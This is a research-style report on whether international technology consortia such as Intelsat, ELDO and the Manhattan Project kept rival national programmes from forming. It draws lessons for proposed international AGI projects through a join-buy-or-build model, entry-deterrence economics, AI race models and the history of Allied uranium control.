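# When International Technology Consortia Prevent Rival National Programmes

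## What counts as a technology consortium and as preventing a rival

In a technology consortium, several states, or bodies they designate, jointly fund and govern a project to develop or run a technology. European governments built the particle physics laboratory CERN this way. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites for its member states. Even the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, had British and Canadian partners. A government that hopes to keep a technology in one place by sharing it needs to know why some joint projects left little room for competitors while others soon had them, sometimes among their own members.

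Plans to build advanced AI jointly have revived the question, because several of them depend on the answer. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, sets out a US-led project modelled on Intelsat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work, and the note's definition also requires the AI to work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The plan requires at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in fact, so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought's overview of the same research, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), observes that such proposals generally require all frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day) to happen inside the project. *International Agreements to Limit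 Frontier AI* (2026) treats a single global project as one condition for relaxing a treaty that restricts AI, and assumes that the treaty would still restrain everyone outside the project.

A joint project might also remove countries' wish to compete. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) studies the satellite precedent. In the paper's online discussion, a co-author wrote that bringing many countries in "removes their incentives to try to develop frontier AI themselves". This claim about motives can be tested against the record of earlier consortia.

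The newest AI consortium, though, is itself a competitor. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. The initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment in a joint laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, a start in the second quarter of 2027, and the aim of relying less on American and Chinese providers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had urged mid-sized economies to combine in much this way. It puts the American share of the world's AI compute (the number of operations used to train or run models) at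 about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5, and argues that mid-sized economies probably cannot reach the frontier separately but could do so together. Pooling may therefore replace several weak national programmes with one stronger rival to the leading states.

### Members and outsiders

Whether a project counts as a consortium depends on who funds it and who controls it. A state that only buys the service, or only signs a treaty limiting the technology, is not a member. Members need not have equal control. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat and would hold 52 per cent in Forethought's proposed AGI project. Private companies can also take part. COMSAT, a company that the US government set up for the purpose, managed Intelsat's system for its first 15 years. The Manhattan Project is a borderline case because one government ran it and paid for most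 of it.

A rival national programme is a state's attempt to build for itself what the consortium provides, whether or not that state is a member. Many past competitors were not national. Intersputnik was a Soviet-led international system, Eutelsat and Arabsat served regional groups of states, and in the early 1960s American officials expected that if they did nothing, the competitor would be a private firm, AT&T. A consortium can therefore succeed against a company without affecting any national programme.

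A threat to build a programme is not itself a rival programme. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI", a joint effort by other democracies modelled on the European aircraft maker, among the threats that allies could use to get the United States to negotiate. Governments make such threats to get better terms of membership. If they drop the threat after joining, that doesn't show that the consortium prevented a rival, because they may never have meant to build one.

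Consortia need different methods to prevent members and outsiders from starting rival programmes. A member has signed an agreement, pays into a common budget and lends engineers to the project, so the other members can bind it by treaty, reward its firms with contracts and absorb money that it might have spent at home. But members also gain knowledge from the project. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which could help them become competitors unless the other ties held them back. Members can also leave and take what they have learned with them.

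A country outside the consortium has made no promises to it, but the consortium can refuse it something it needs, persuade other suppliers to refuse as well, or offer it something for holding back. Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project shows how much the rules for members and non-members can differ. Members would need the project's approval and oversight to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations, and in return would get votes, profits and the right to buy the best chips. Non-members that stayed below the same limit and refrained from attacks would get paid access to models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and promises to respect their sovereignty. Non-members that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. This penalty works only against a country that needs the trade, so it is weakest against a large state with its own chips and its own market.

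A consortium's membership therefore determines which potential rivals its treaty obligations can restrain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, and rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. Treaty obligations within such a partnership could restrain Britain or Japan, but not China, which has the second-largest stock of compute.

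### A scale of outcomes

A yes or no is too coarse to describe whether a consortium "prevented" a rival, so this report distinguishes five outcomes. Each has an example from communications satellites or rockets. The rocket examples involve the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), through which European states built a satellite launcher together in the 1960s.

1. Not attempted: no programme starts. European governments considered threatening to set up their own satellite system in the early 1960s and, as Forethought recounts, realised that the state of their technology made it impossible.
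2. Absorbed into the consortium: the people, money or hardware of a national programme pass to the joint one. Britain's Blue Streak missile became the first stage of ELDO's rocket, as Darling describes in *ELDO (European Launcher Development Organisation)*.
3. Delayed: the rival appears, but later than it otherwise would have. Intelsat's first agreements ruled out regional satellite systems, and these began to compete only in the 1980s.
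4. Built but marginal: the rival works, or nearly works, and matters little. Smith (1970), writing in *The Spectator*, judged Britain's own Black Arrow rocket far too small to launch commercial satellites.
5. Built and competitive: the rival does the job well enough to take users from the consortium or let a state do without it. The regional satellite systems had reached this point by the end of the 1980s.

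Regional satellites appear twice because the verdict depends on when it is made. Someone assessing them in 1975 would have called them prevented. "Delayed" is also the hardest of the five verdicts to establish, since it rests on a guess about when the rival would have appeared without the consortium.

How much delay counts as success depends on the founders' goal. Forethought's plan proposes a temporary monopoly and treats the ability to pause for even a few months as very valuable. The relevant measure for that goal is the consortium's technology lead, meaning the time an outsider would need to match its current capabilities, and delaying a rival by two years is a success. A government trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would consider the same delay a failure.

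The scale measures how much of a rival survives, not whether its disappearance is good. People who agree on the history can disagree about that. Forethought tentatively favours an AGI monopoly under a coalition of democracies because it would allow time to deal with the risks, though it worries about concentrated power and bad decisions. Abecassis and colleagues see dependence on two leading states as the danger and want a competitor. Evidence that a treaty clause held off competing systems for fifteen years, for example, would encourage Forethought but alarm Abecassis and colleagues.

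### Why prevention is hard to prove

A programme that was prevented from starting is hard to detect because it has no budget line, director or test site. The closest scholarly treatment of this problem concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that American sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes already under way because they mainly deter countries from starting them. In his account, once Congress had made the threat credible in the late 1970s, leaders of countries that depended on the United States could foresee the penalty and did not begin. The countries that went ahead were insulated from American pressure, so sanctions had little effect on them. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, contributors also emphasise that observers rarely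 see sanctions work because leaders anticipate the penalty.

A hypothetical example shows how a record of national programmes can mislead. Suppose ten governments could build a technology, and a consortium threatens to cut off supplies to any that try. Six depend on those supplies and never start because of the threat. The other four do not need the supplies, and all of them finish. Counting only the programmes that began would suggest that the threat stopped none of four, when it stopped six of the ten governments. But if the six had never wanted the technology, the threat would have stopped no government, and the record would look the same.

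Miller addresses this problem by comparing countries that depended heavily on the United States with countries that did not, and the years before the threat became credible with the years after. He uses a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000 and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. This is much better than counting failures, but some doubt remains because a country that depends on the United States for its security also has American protection, which is itself a reason to do without a bomb.

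A second difficulty, at least as serious, is that consortia often form where one state already leads, and the lead by itself may keep others out. Forethought's Intelsat study counts the organisation's near-monopoly of international satellite communications, which lasted more than a decade, among its achievements. It also reports that the United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone, and that COMSAT had contracted the first satellite before the other members signed. The Europeans gave up the idea of a rival because their own technology was not advanced enough, which would presumably have been just as true without Intelsat. Crediting Intelsat with preventing a rival would require comparing it with how other states would have responded to a system run by the United States or AT&T with the same lead. High cost creates a similar problem. The expense that led European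 states to pool their money in CERN would also have discouraged any of them from building a second laboratory alone.

Miller could draw on dozens of countries over fifty years. Large technology consortia are few, they differ in technology and decade, and most of their founders used several means at once, so no statistical method will separate the effect of a treaty clause from that of a launch monopoly. The best-known cases are also a biased sample, because failed consortia make less attractive models. Forethought notes that writers on AGI usually turn to the Manhattan Project and CERN, both of which delivered what their founders wanted.

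### Evidence that helps

Internal government papers come closest to filling the gap, because officials sometimes wrote down what they hoped to prevent. In *Memorandum for the Record*, a State Department note of a debriefing, Goodby (1966) reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to push other countries' technical capacity into space projects and away from military hardware. An April 1966 telegram in the same archive applies the idea to ELDO. One reason it gives for valuing a multilateral rocket programme is that the programme would "absorb manpower and financial resources" that might otherwise go to national ones.

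By July the idea had become policy, and Rostow (1966) circulated the terms of American help in a White House memorandum, *U. S. Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*. ELDO's members were not to use the help for their own nuclear missiles or for communications satellites outside Intelsat's single global system, with an exception for the American defence network. The terms included easier export licences for ELDO, which the drafters described as a device "to give ELDO items priority and access beyond European national vehicle programs". The United States, which did not belong to ELDO, was supporting a consortium of other countries in order to weaken those countries' national programmes.

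Documents of this kind prove intention, which is easier to prove than effect. Britain paid 38.79 per cent of ELDO's budget, more than any other member, and still built Black Arrow. Proving an effect requires papers from the government that held back, recording the option it gave up and why. The American files contain something close to this, but only at second hand. In April 1966 the US embassy in Paris reported that possible American cooperation was the only new argument for ELDO that had impressed the British prime minister, and that it had helped to reverse a decision to leave. That report concerns Britain's decision to stay in a consortium and does not show that Britain abandoned a rocket.

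Timing is a simpler test and helps rule out false credit. Blue Streak counts as absorbed, but Darling dates its cancellation to April 1960, before Britain proposed the joint launcher, so the consortium cannot be credited with ending it. The evidence on regional satellites is less clear. They became a competitive force after a revised Intelsat agreement of 1973 made them more acceptable, which is consistent with the earlier rule having held them back. But European technology was improving over the same years, which could explain the change equally well.

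Budgets can settle some of these disputes because they can show where a consortium's money came from. If a ministry closes a national programme and sends its funds to the consortium, the consortium has literally absorbed the programme's funding. It also helps to know where the money would go if the consortium ended. In 1966, Dutch sources told American diplomats that the French military would welcome ELDO's collapse, since France's contribution could then go to national programmes, mainly military ones. This is hearsay about one faction in one government, but a historian can check how much money was involved and where it would have gone.

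### The means of prevention

The bluntest means is a controlled input, which is a material, machine or service that a programme cannot do without and that the consortium or its leading member can withhold. Uranium served this purpose for the Manhattan Project, and rocket launches and satellite components did so in Intelsat's time. Cost alone can have the same effect. Treaties can create legal exclusivity by reserving an activity to one body or obliging members not to set up a competing one. Contracts tie in a member's industry through its work share, the part of the project's contracts that goes to that country's firms. The consortium can also offer supply or partnership in return for restraint. The value of that offer depends on reliability of supply, meaning the other state's estimate of how likely the consortium is to keep serving it on the agreed terms. Supplier countries can coordinate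 their export controls, the national rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The founders also choose whom to admit, and a state they turn away has a new reason to build for itself. All of these means affect each government's decision whether to join, buy or build.

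## How a state decides to join, buy or build

A government that wants a technology which a consortium already offers can join, buy the service as an outside customer, build the technology itself or do without it. A small model puts these choices on one scale. Building is worth

p(V + A) − C

where p is the chance that the national programme succeeds, V is the value of the capability, A is the extra value of owning it and C is the cost of the programme. A can include work for domestic firms, prestige, and the freedom to use the technology in a dispute where the other members would refuse it. Joining is worth

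rB − F

where r is reliability of supply, expressed here as a probability, B is the value of access through the consortium and F is the fee. B is usually smaller than V, since members share capacity and follow common rules. Doing without is worth zero.

As an illustration, suppose V = 100, A = 0, p = 0.5 and C = 30. Building is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. If B = 60, r = 0.8 and F = 15, joining is worth 0.8 × 60 − 15 = 33. The state therefore joins, even though a working system of its own would be worth 100 and access to someone else's only 60.

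Modest changes reverse the decision. If the government comes to believe that supply is only 50 per cent reliable, joining is worth 15 and the state builds. If r stays at 0.8 but ownership carries an extra value of A = 30, building is worth 35 and the state narrowly prefers to build. If A returns to zero and p falls to 0.3, perhaps because the programme cannot get a critical material, building is worth nothing and the state joins.

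Buying follows the same formula as joining, with different numbers. A customer typically pays less up front but has no vote to defend its supply. At B = 60, r = 0.6 and a price of 10, buying is worth 26, which makes it an acceptable second choice for a state that the founders turn away. If they also refuse to sell to it, building, worth 20, becomes its best choice. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) model how a company chooses between buying from a supplier and owning the asset. They find that when sunk costs (spending that nobody can recover) are large, the buyer signs a supply agreement if the asset would also suit other buyers, and owns the asset if it suits only that buyer. By analogy, a state can safely buy ordinary telephone circuits but has more reason to own a link designed for its nuclear forces.

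C includes only money the state has yet to spend. If it has already spent 20 of the 30, finishing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, more than the 33 from joining, so an offer that would have stopped the programme at the start now fails. This may help explain the poor record Miller found for sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes already under way.

### What each means of prevention changes

Each way of preventing a rival programme acts on at least one term in the model, but most also have a side effect that makes a rival more likely.

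| Means | Intended effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a controlled input | Lowers p or raises C | Lowers r |
| High cost of the technology | Raises C | Raises F, because members share the cost |
| Treaty clause against competing systems | Raises C by the price of breaking a treaty | Lowers B for a member with special needs |
| Work share | Lowers F, net of the contracts won | Raises p, because the member's firms learn |
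| Offer of supply or partnership | Raises B and r | Raises p if know-how comes with it |
| Shared export controls | Lower p and raise C | Lower r |
| Choice of members | Makes joining possible for those admitted | Leaves the others to buy, build or do without |

Denial is the most awkward case because it can lead a state to build instead of join. Suppose the consortium's leading member refuses to sell the state a component, which cuts p from 0.5 to 0.4 and the value of building from 20 to 10. The government also concludes that the consortium might abandon it in a quarrel, so r falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Joining is now worth only 9, so a state that was about to join builds instead, with a worse programme than it would have had before. Denial makes joining more attractive relative to building only if the fall in p multiplied by (V + A) exceeds the fall in r multiplied by B. Britain made a similar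 choice when it decided to build its own bomb after the United States ended their wartime atomic cooperation.

Other governments are also watching. A refusal aimed at one country lowers p for that country alone, but it can lower r everywhere.

### Why a state may join and build at once

A state can also pay for both, using its own system if the programme succeeds and falling back on the consortium if it fails. If the two outcomes are independent, doing both is worth

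p(V + A) + (1 − p)rB − C − F.

With the original numbers, doing both is worth 29, less than the 33 from joining alone. But when reliability r is between 0.5 and about 0.67, doing both is worth more than joining or building alone. The state therefore starts a national programme once r drops below about 0.67, and remains a member until r drops below 0.5. This means a consortium can keep all its members even as some of them build rival programmes. A higher ownership value A has a similar effect. With A = 30 and r back at 0.8, doing both is worth 44, compared with 35 for building alone.

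The formula leaves out two other benefits of joining a consortium while running a national programme. The state's engineers can learn things in the consortium that raise p, and its diplomats can use the national programme to bargain with the other members. Britain did both with rockets, as a member of ELDO and through its own Black Arrow programme.

### How an established supplier deters entry

Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which an incumbent firm tries to keep a newcomer out of its market. *Strategic Investment*, a set of lecture slides by Ellison at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from three outcomes that the economist Joe Bain distinguished in 1956. Entry is blockaded if the newcomer would stay out even if the incumbent ignored it. It is deterred if the incumbent has to change its behaviour to keep the newcomer out, and accommodated if keeping the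 newcomer out is impossible or too expensive. A consortium deserves credit only for deterred entry, because a state for which p(V + A) is less than C would not have built its own programme anyway.

Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, analysed how an established firm's decisions before entry can influence what a newcomer expects afterwards. In models of this kind, the incumbent builds a large plant so that the newcomer expects a full market and low prices. Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, considers a newcomer that cannot enter below a minimum size. Capacity that the incumbent would leave idle after entry does not deter the newcomer, who can predict that it will stand idle. In Maskin's numerical example, the incumbent earns more by deterring a competitor than by accepting one only if the newcomer's smallest workable plant is at least about 15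 per cent of the output at which price just covers cost. Uncertainty about demand or costs further narrows the range of sizes at which deterrence is worthwhile, since the incumbent would cut production in bad times and must build even more capacity to be convincing. A consortium's promise of cheap and plentiful service likewise deters only governments that expect the service to stay cheap after a rival appears, and it works best where a rival cannot start small.

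Contracts can also deter entry. Ellison illustrates an argument by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton with a numerical example. A buyer values a product at 1, the incumbent can make it for 0.5, and a possible newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer agrees to pay the incumbent 0.75, or a penalty of 0.5 for buying elsewhere. The newcomer can now enter only if its cost is below 0.25, rather than 0.5, because its price must compensate the buyer for the penalty. The buyer's expected gain is 0.25 with or without the contract, while the incumbent's rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. A slightly lower contract price would leave both the buyer and the incumbent better off at the newcomer's expense. A consortium member might likewise accept a clause against competing systems in return for better terms, without any pressure from the leading state.

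In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will outspend a challenger to patent a new technology first. A monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together, so the monopolist would lose more from the challenger's success than the challenger would gain. Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) recount that the monopolist may then leave the patent unused, having obtained it only to keep others out.

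Two economists disputed Gilbert and Newbery's assumptions. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result holds only if nobody can sell a patent later. If sales are possible, the more efficient developer wins the race. One firm still ends up with the whole market, but either could buy out the other. A consortium can do the equivalent by absorbing a rival's design or admitting its owner. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped the assumption that research succeeds with certainty. The incumbent then invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. The usual explanation is that a firm already earning monopoly profits is in less of a hurry to replace their source. A consortium with a working system may be slow to replace it for the same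 reason. Research in advanced technology is much closer to the uncertain research in Reinganum's model than to the certain research in Gilbert and Newbery's.

How well a technology lead deters rivals depends on how easily they can overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues) models two firms in a research race that would be profitable for one of them but not for both. If experience alone determines the chance of discovery, a follower can never gain experience faster than the leader. It drops out immediately, even if its chance of winning is almost as good, because both firms can foresee that the leader will reach the point of profitability first. When research has several stages, a follower has a reason to stay in because it may complete a stage before the leader does. Secrecy also gives it a reason to stay, since it can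 catch up before the leader notices. A consortium's lead should therefore discourage outsiders most in a technology that advances by accumulated experience, and least where a new method can make that experience obsolete.

### The hold-up problem

When a consortium prevents national programmes, the states that gave them up lose bargaining power. In the worked example, the consortium can at first charge the state up to 28. At that fee, joining and building are each worth 20 to the state. If its engineers disperse after it joins and p falls to 0.3, building is worth nothing, and the consortium can raise the fee to almost 48 before the state would rather leave.

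Economists call this hold-up. One party commits itself and loses its alternatives, and the other then worsens the terms. A government that foresees the higher fee may refuse to join even at 15 and build its own programme instead, although that price would have suited both it and the consortium.

Relying on other states for a technology may also carry political risks. In *States Held Hostage*, Carnegie (2014) argues that states forgo productive investments that would give another state leverage over their foreign policy. Carnegie tests this on the World Trade Organization and finds that membership increases trade most between politically dissimilar states, which have the most to fear from each other, and that it also increases trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts. If the finding applies to technology consortia, enforceable rules on prices and supply would be most effective at retaining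 the members that least trust the consortium's leader.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this problem in the world economy. A dominant country supplies a service, such as international payments, that becomes more productive as more countries use it. These economies of scale make the alternatives poor and give the supplier power to demand concessions. Other governments anticipate the demands, so they subsidise home alternatives and restrict use of the foreign service. In the simplest version, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them end up worse off than they would be with neither the coercion nor the defences against it. If the dominant country can commit to limiting its demands, the others return to its service, and both its power and their welfare rise.

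Clayton and colleagues also find that a supplier's power grows faster than its market share. Moving from 85 to 95 per cent control of an input makes a large difference, because a medium-sized country has a workable alternative when other suppliers hold those ten percentage points. A rival whose sales make it look "built but marginal" may therefore be very useful to its owner, who needs it mainly as protection against higher fees or political demands.

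### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when a leading state could keep a laggard out of a race by giving it technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which assists civil nuclear programmes and checks that countries do not divert them to weapons. In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both. Neither knows how many more discoveries it needs to reach a decisive breakthrough, which the paper calls transformative AI. The breakthrough brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting cost. Until then, the states split the benefits of the knowledge they have in common, and only the leader benefits from knowledge the laggard lacks.

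Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, both return to racing for good. As long as the bargain holds, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents.

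Whether both sides would accept a deal depends on the gap between leader and laggard. If the everyday benefits of research are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, in some cases even without a deal. With larger benefits and high stakes, the gap may have to be moderate for both to cooperate. In one numerical case, they cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share. Reducing the loser's cost from 4 to 1 per period, where research costs 1, makes cooperation impossible at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from losing. If everyday benefits are high enough, the two race whatever the gap.

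Stafford and Trager compare this bargain with simple payments. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap between them grows, and in many cases the leader could eventually stop paying without provoking a race. The laggard would therefore resume research before that point, and the leader, anticipating this, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the agreement fails because of the hold-up problem. Sharing knowledge avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to carry out its threat to race, although for some parameter values in the model only payments work.

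A consortium that wants outsiders to trust its promises therefore faces a trade-off. Sharing know-how keeps p high, which protects the recipient if the terms worsen. Selling access without the know-how keeps p low, but the offer should then work more like a payment and so be harder to believe.

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold in some cases where the leader cannot see the laggard's research, and in others where the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. Racing also remains possible in their model, so two governments might not reach such a deal. Persuading the leader may be the harder part. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning an AI race could gain from a treaty, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe. It adds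 that a laggard could offer concessions if the leader is still unwilling.

### Races and the number of competitors

The case for fewer programmes often rests on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that the project avoids disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

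If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them and μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. With μ = 1 and e = 1, five teams face an 80 per cent risk and two teams a 50 per cent risk. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two. Mergers therefore help in this version of the model, unless they create hostile blocs. For example, five teams with e = 0.4 face the same 50 per cent risk as two with e = 1. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters greatly, additional teams reduce the danger, because a weak team that took risks is less likely to win.

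Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given, so their model offers a reason to prevent rivals but no evidence that a consortium would do so. They also find that teams usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this knowledge can calm the race if states discover they are far apart in capability, or intensify it if they discover they are close.

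### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. In a real government, the finance ministry worries about C and F, the armed forces care about A, and companies favour whichever choice brings them contracts. Broz and Schneider emphasise that the effectiveness and legitimacy of international organisations depend on support from political actors at home. An election can therefore turn a member into a builder even if the technology and the terms of membership stay the same.

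The worked example also has each state deciding alone. If two states share the cost of 30 and each gets full use of the result, building is worth 35 to each, more than the 33 from joining. States that would have joined if deciding alone may therefore prefer to set up a second consortium together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises this possibility for American allies shut out of a US-only AI project. They would slow the American project by moving their resources to a joint project of their own, though according to the paper such a project would probably not be fully credible.

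A can include prestige, but nobody can measure prestige directly. If we infer that A was large whenever a state built an expensive and unnecessary system, the model would fit every possible outcome. The model helps explain a decision only where independent evidence shows what ownership was worth to the state, or where A stayed roughly constant while reliability, cost or access to an input changed.

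## Control of uranium and secrets: the Manhattan Project

Withholding an input should work best when a technology depends on one scarce material and on methods that outsiders do not know. The atomic bomb seemed to be such a technology in 1945. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb-maker must either separate out the uranium-235 in enormous plants or use reactors to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Both routes require many tons of uranium, which geologists then thought was rare. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the ore and keep the methods secret. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain, a partner in the original project, tested one in 1952.

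### The terms of the partnership

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before the United States did. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, and the government decided to go ahead, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The British shared the report with American scientists, whose project soon outgrew Britain's. By 1943 Britain could not afford to build the plants in the middle of a war, so Churchill sought a share in the American effort.

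Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other. Each also needed the other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving information to a third country. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian supervised the arrangement from Washington.

The rules on sharing knowledge mattered most for what followed. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson's State Department memorandum of the early 1950s, quotes them. Scientists working on the same research were to exchange everything. The two sides would share information about the design, construction and operation of large plants only when the committee approved it, case by case. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw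 from the work after the war. No clause stopped Britain from making its own bomb.

The United States paid nearly all the cost, about $2 billion, and built the plants. Britain contributed its early research and sent scientists, about two dozen of them to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Canada supplied uranium from a mine at Great Bear Lake and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal, where several French refugees also worked. Britain gave up production work at home and moved its staff to North America, so its first national programme counts as "absorbed into the consortium".

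### Buying up the ore

On 13 June 1944 the partners set up a joint buying agency, the Combined Development Trust, under General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves had already started a secret survey of uranium in more than fifty countries. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the purchases from Congress.

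The Trust's largest acquisition was uranium from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, accepted terms in September 1944. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) enclosed an agreement to deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. The United States and Britain also got first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium, which can also yield bomb material, until ten years after the contract was complete. Belgium could keep some ore for research and ordinary industry, but promised to use it for energy only if both governments agreed, which gave them a veto over any Belgian atomic programme. In return, they would let Belgium take part on fair terms if they ever used the ore for commercial power.

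The partners kept buying after the war. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* records that Groves reported two more Congo contracts to the committee in December 1945. In Travancore, a princely state in southern India, British negotiators had stopped the mining of thorium-bearing sands and gained full control of their export. The Trust was seeking every deposit in Portugal, because together they held enough uranium for extensive experiments. Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years, leaving nothing for later buyers. The committee reaffirmed the aim of exclusive control over all supplies worldwide, at least until the great powers reached a wider arrangement. The Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal for such an arrangement, failed.

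A day or so earlier, Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, had put the share of uranium output controlled by the Trust's countries at 97 per cent. This figure covered only countries that were already producing, though later accounts often repeat it as a share of the world's uranium. Among large, poorer deposits that miners could soon develop, Groves gave the British Empire 60 per cent, all in South Africa, and Sweden the other 40. Among deposits worth mining only if cost did not matter, the Trust's share fell to 35 per cent, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves doubted that the Soviet Union could use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

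The letter also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. That assumption makes the 97 per cent figure much less reassuring. Clayton and colleagues found that a supplier's power rises steeply as its share nears 100 per cent, but their finding concerns an input that buyers need every year in proportion to their output. A first bomb takes a fixed quantity, which a determined government can collect from sources no mining company would exploit.

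Groves expected the monopoly to last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces three forecasts he gave in the autumn of 1945. In September he gave the Soviet Union three years for the science and five for the industrial problems with a major effort, or seven to ten years in all at a normal peacetime pace. In October he gave any great power 5 to 20 years, and in November he gave the Soviets 15 to 20 if they worked in complete secrecy. According to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Groves told American magazine readers as late as June 1948 that the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade even if it had had the full blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

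The Soviet test came on 29 August 1949. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz had been much closer, predicting in 1946 that a foreign bomb would take about five years. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and the secrets Groves knew included how much ore the Trust had bought.

### Where the Soviet Union found uranium

The Soviet uranium shortage was real. Geologists knew of deposits in Central Asia, but they were scattered and poor, and the government had seen little reason to pay for mining them. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that the country had 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940 and that extraction cost ten times as much as for any other metal. By the spring of 1945 the secret police, who ran the mines with prison labour, had only 430 tons of ore, most of it waste rock. The laboratory of Igor Kurchatov, the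 project's scientific director, had seven tons of uranium oxide that May, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000).

The Soviet Union first eased its uranium shortage with material from Germany. Soviet physicists went there with the secret police in May 1945. Two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from a factory's records that a trading company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. Under interrogation, the company's manager said it had gone to Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and in the last of them Khariton and Kikoin found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery. Another team found nearly 100 tons at Oranienburg, in a plant that American aircraft had bombed on Groves's orders. Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of uranium compounds.

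American troops got to a larger stock first, and Holloway describes how they removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to pass to the Soviet zone. But the Soviet Union's 300 tons were enough to begin with. The first Soviet experimental reactor, which started in December 1946, held 46 tons of uranium, and the reactor that made plutonium for the bomb took a first load of 150 tons. Oleynikov concludes that German uranium alone could have filled both.

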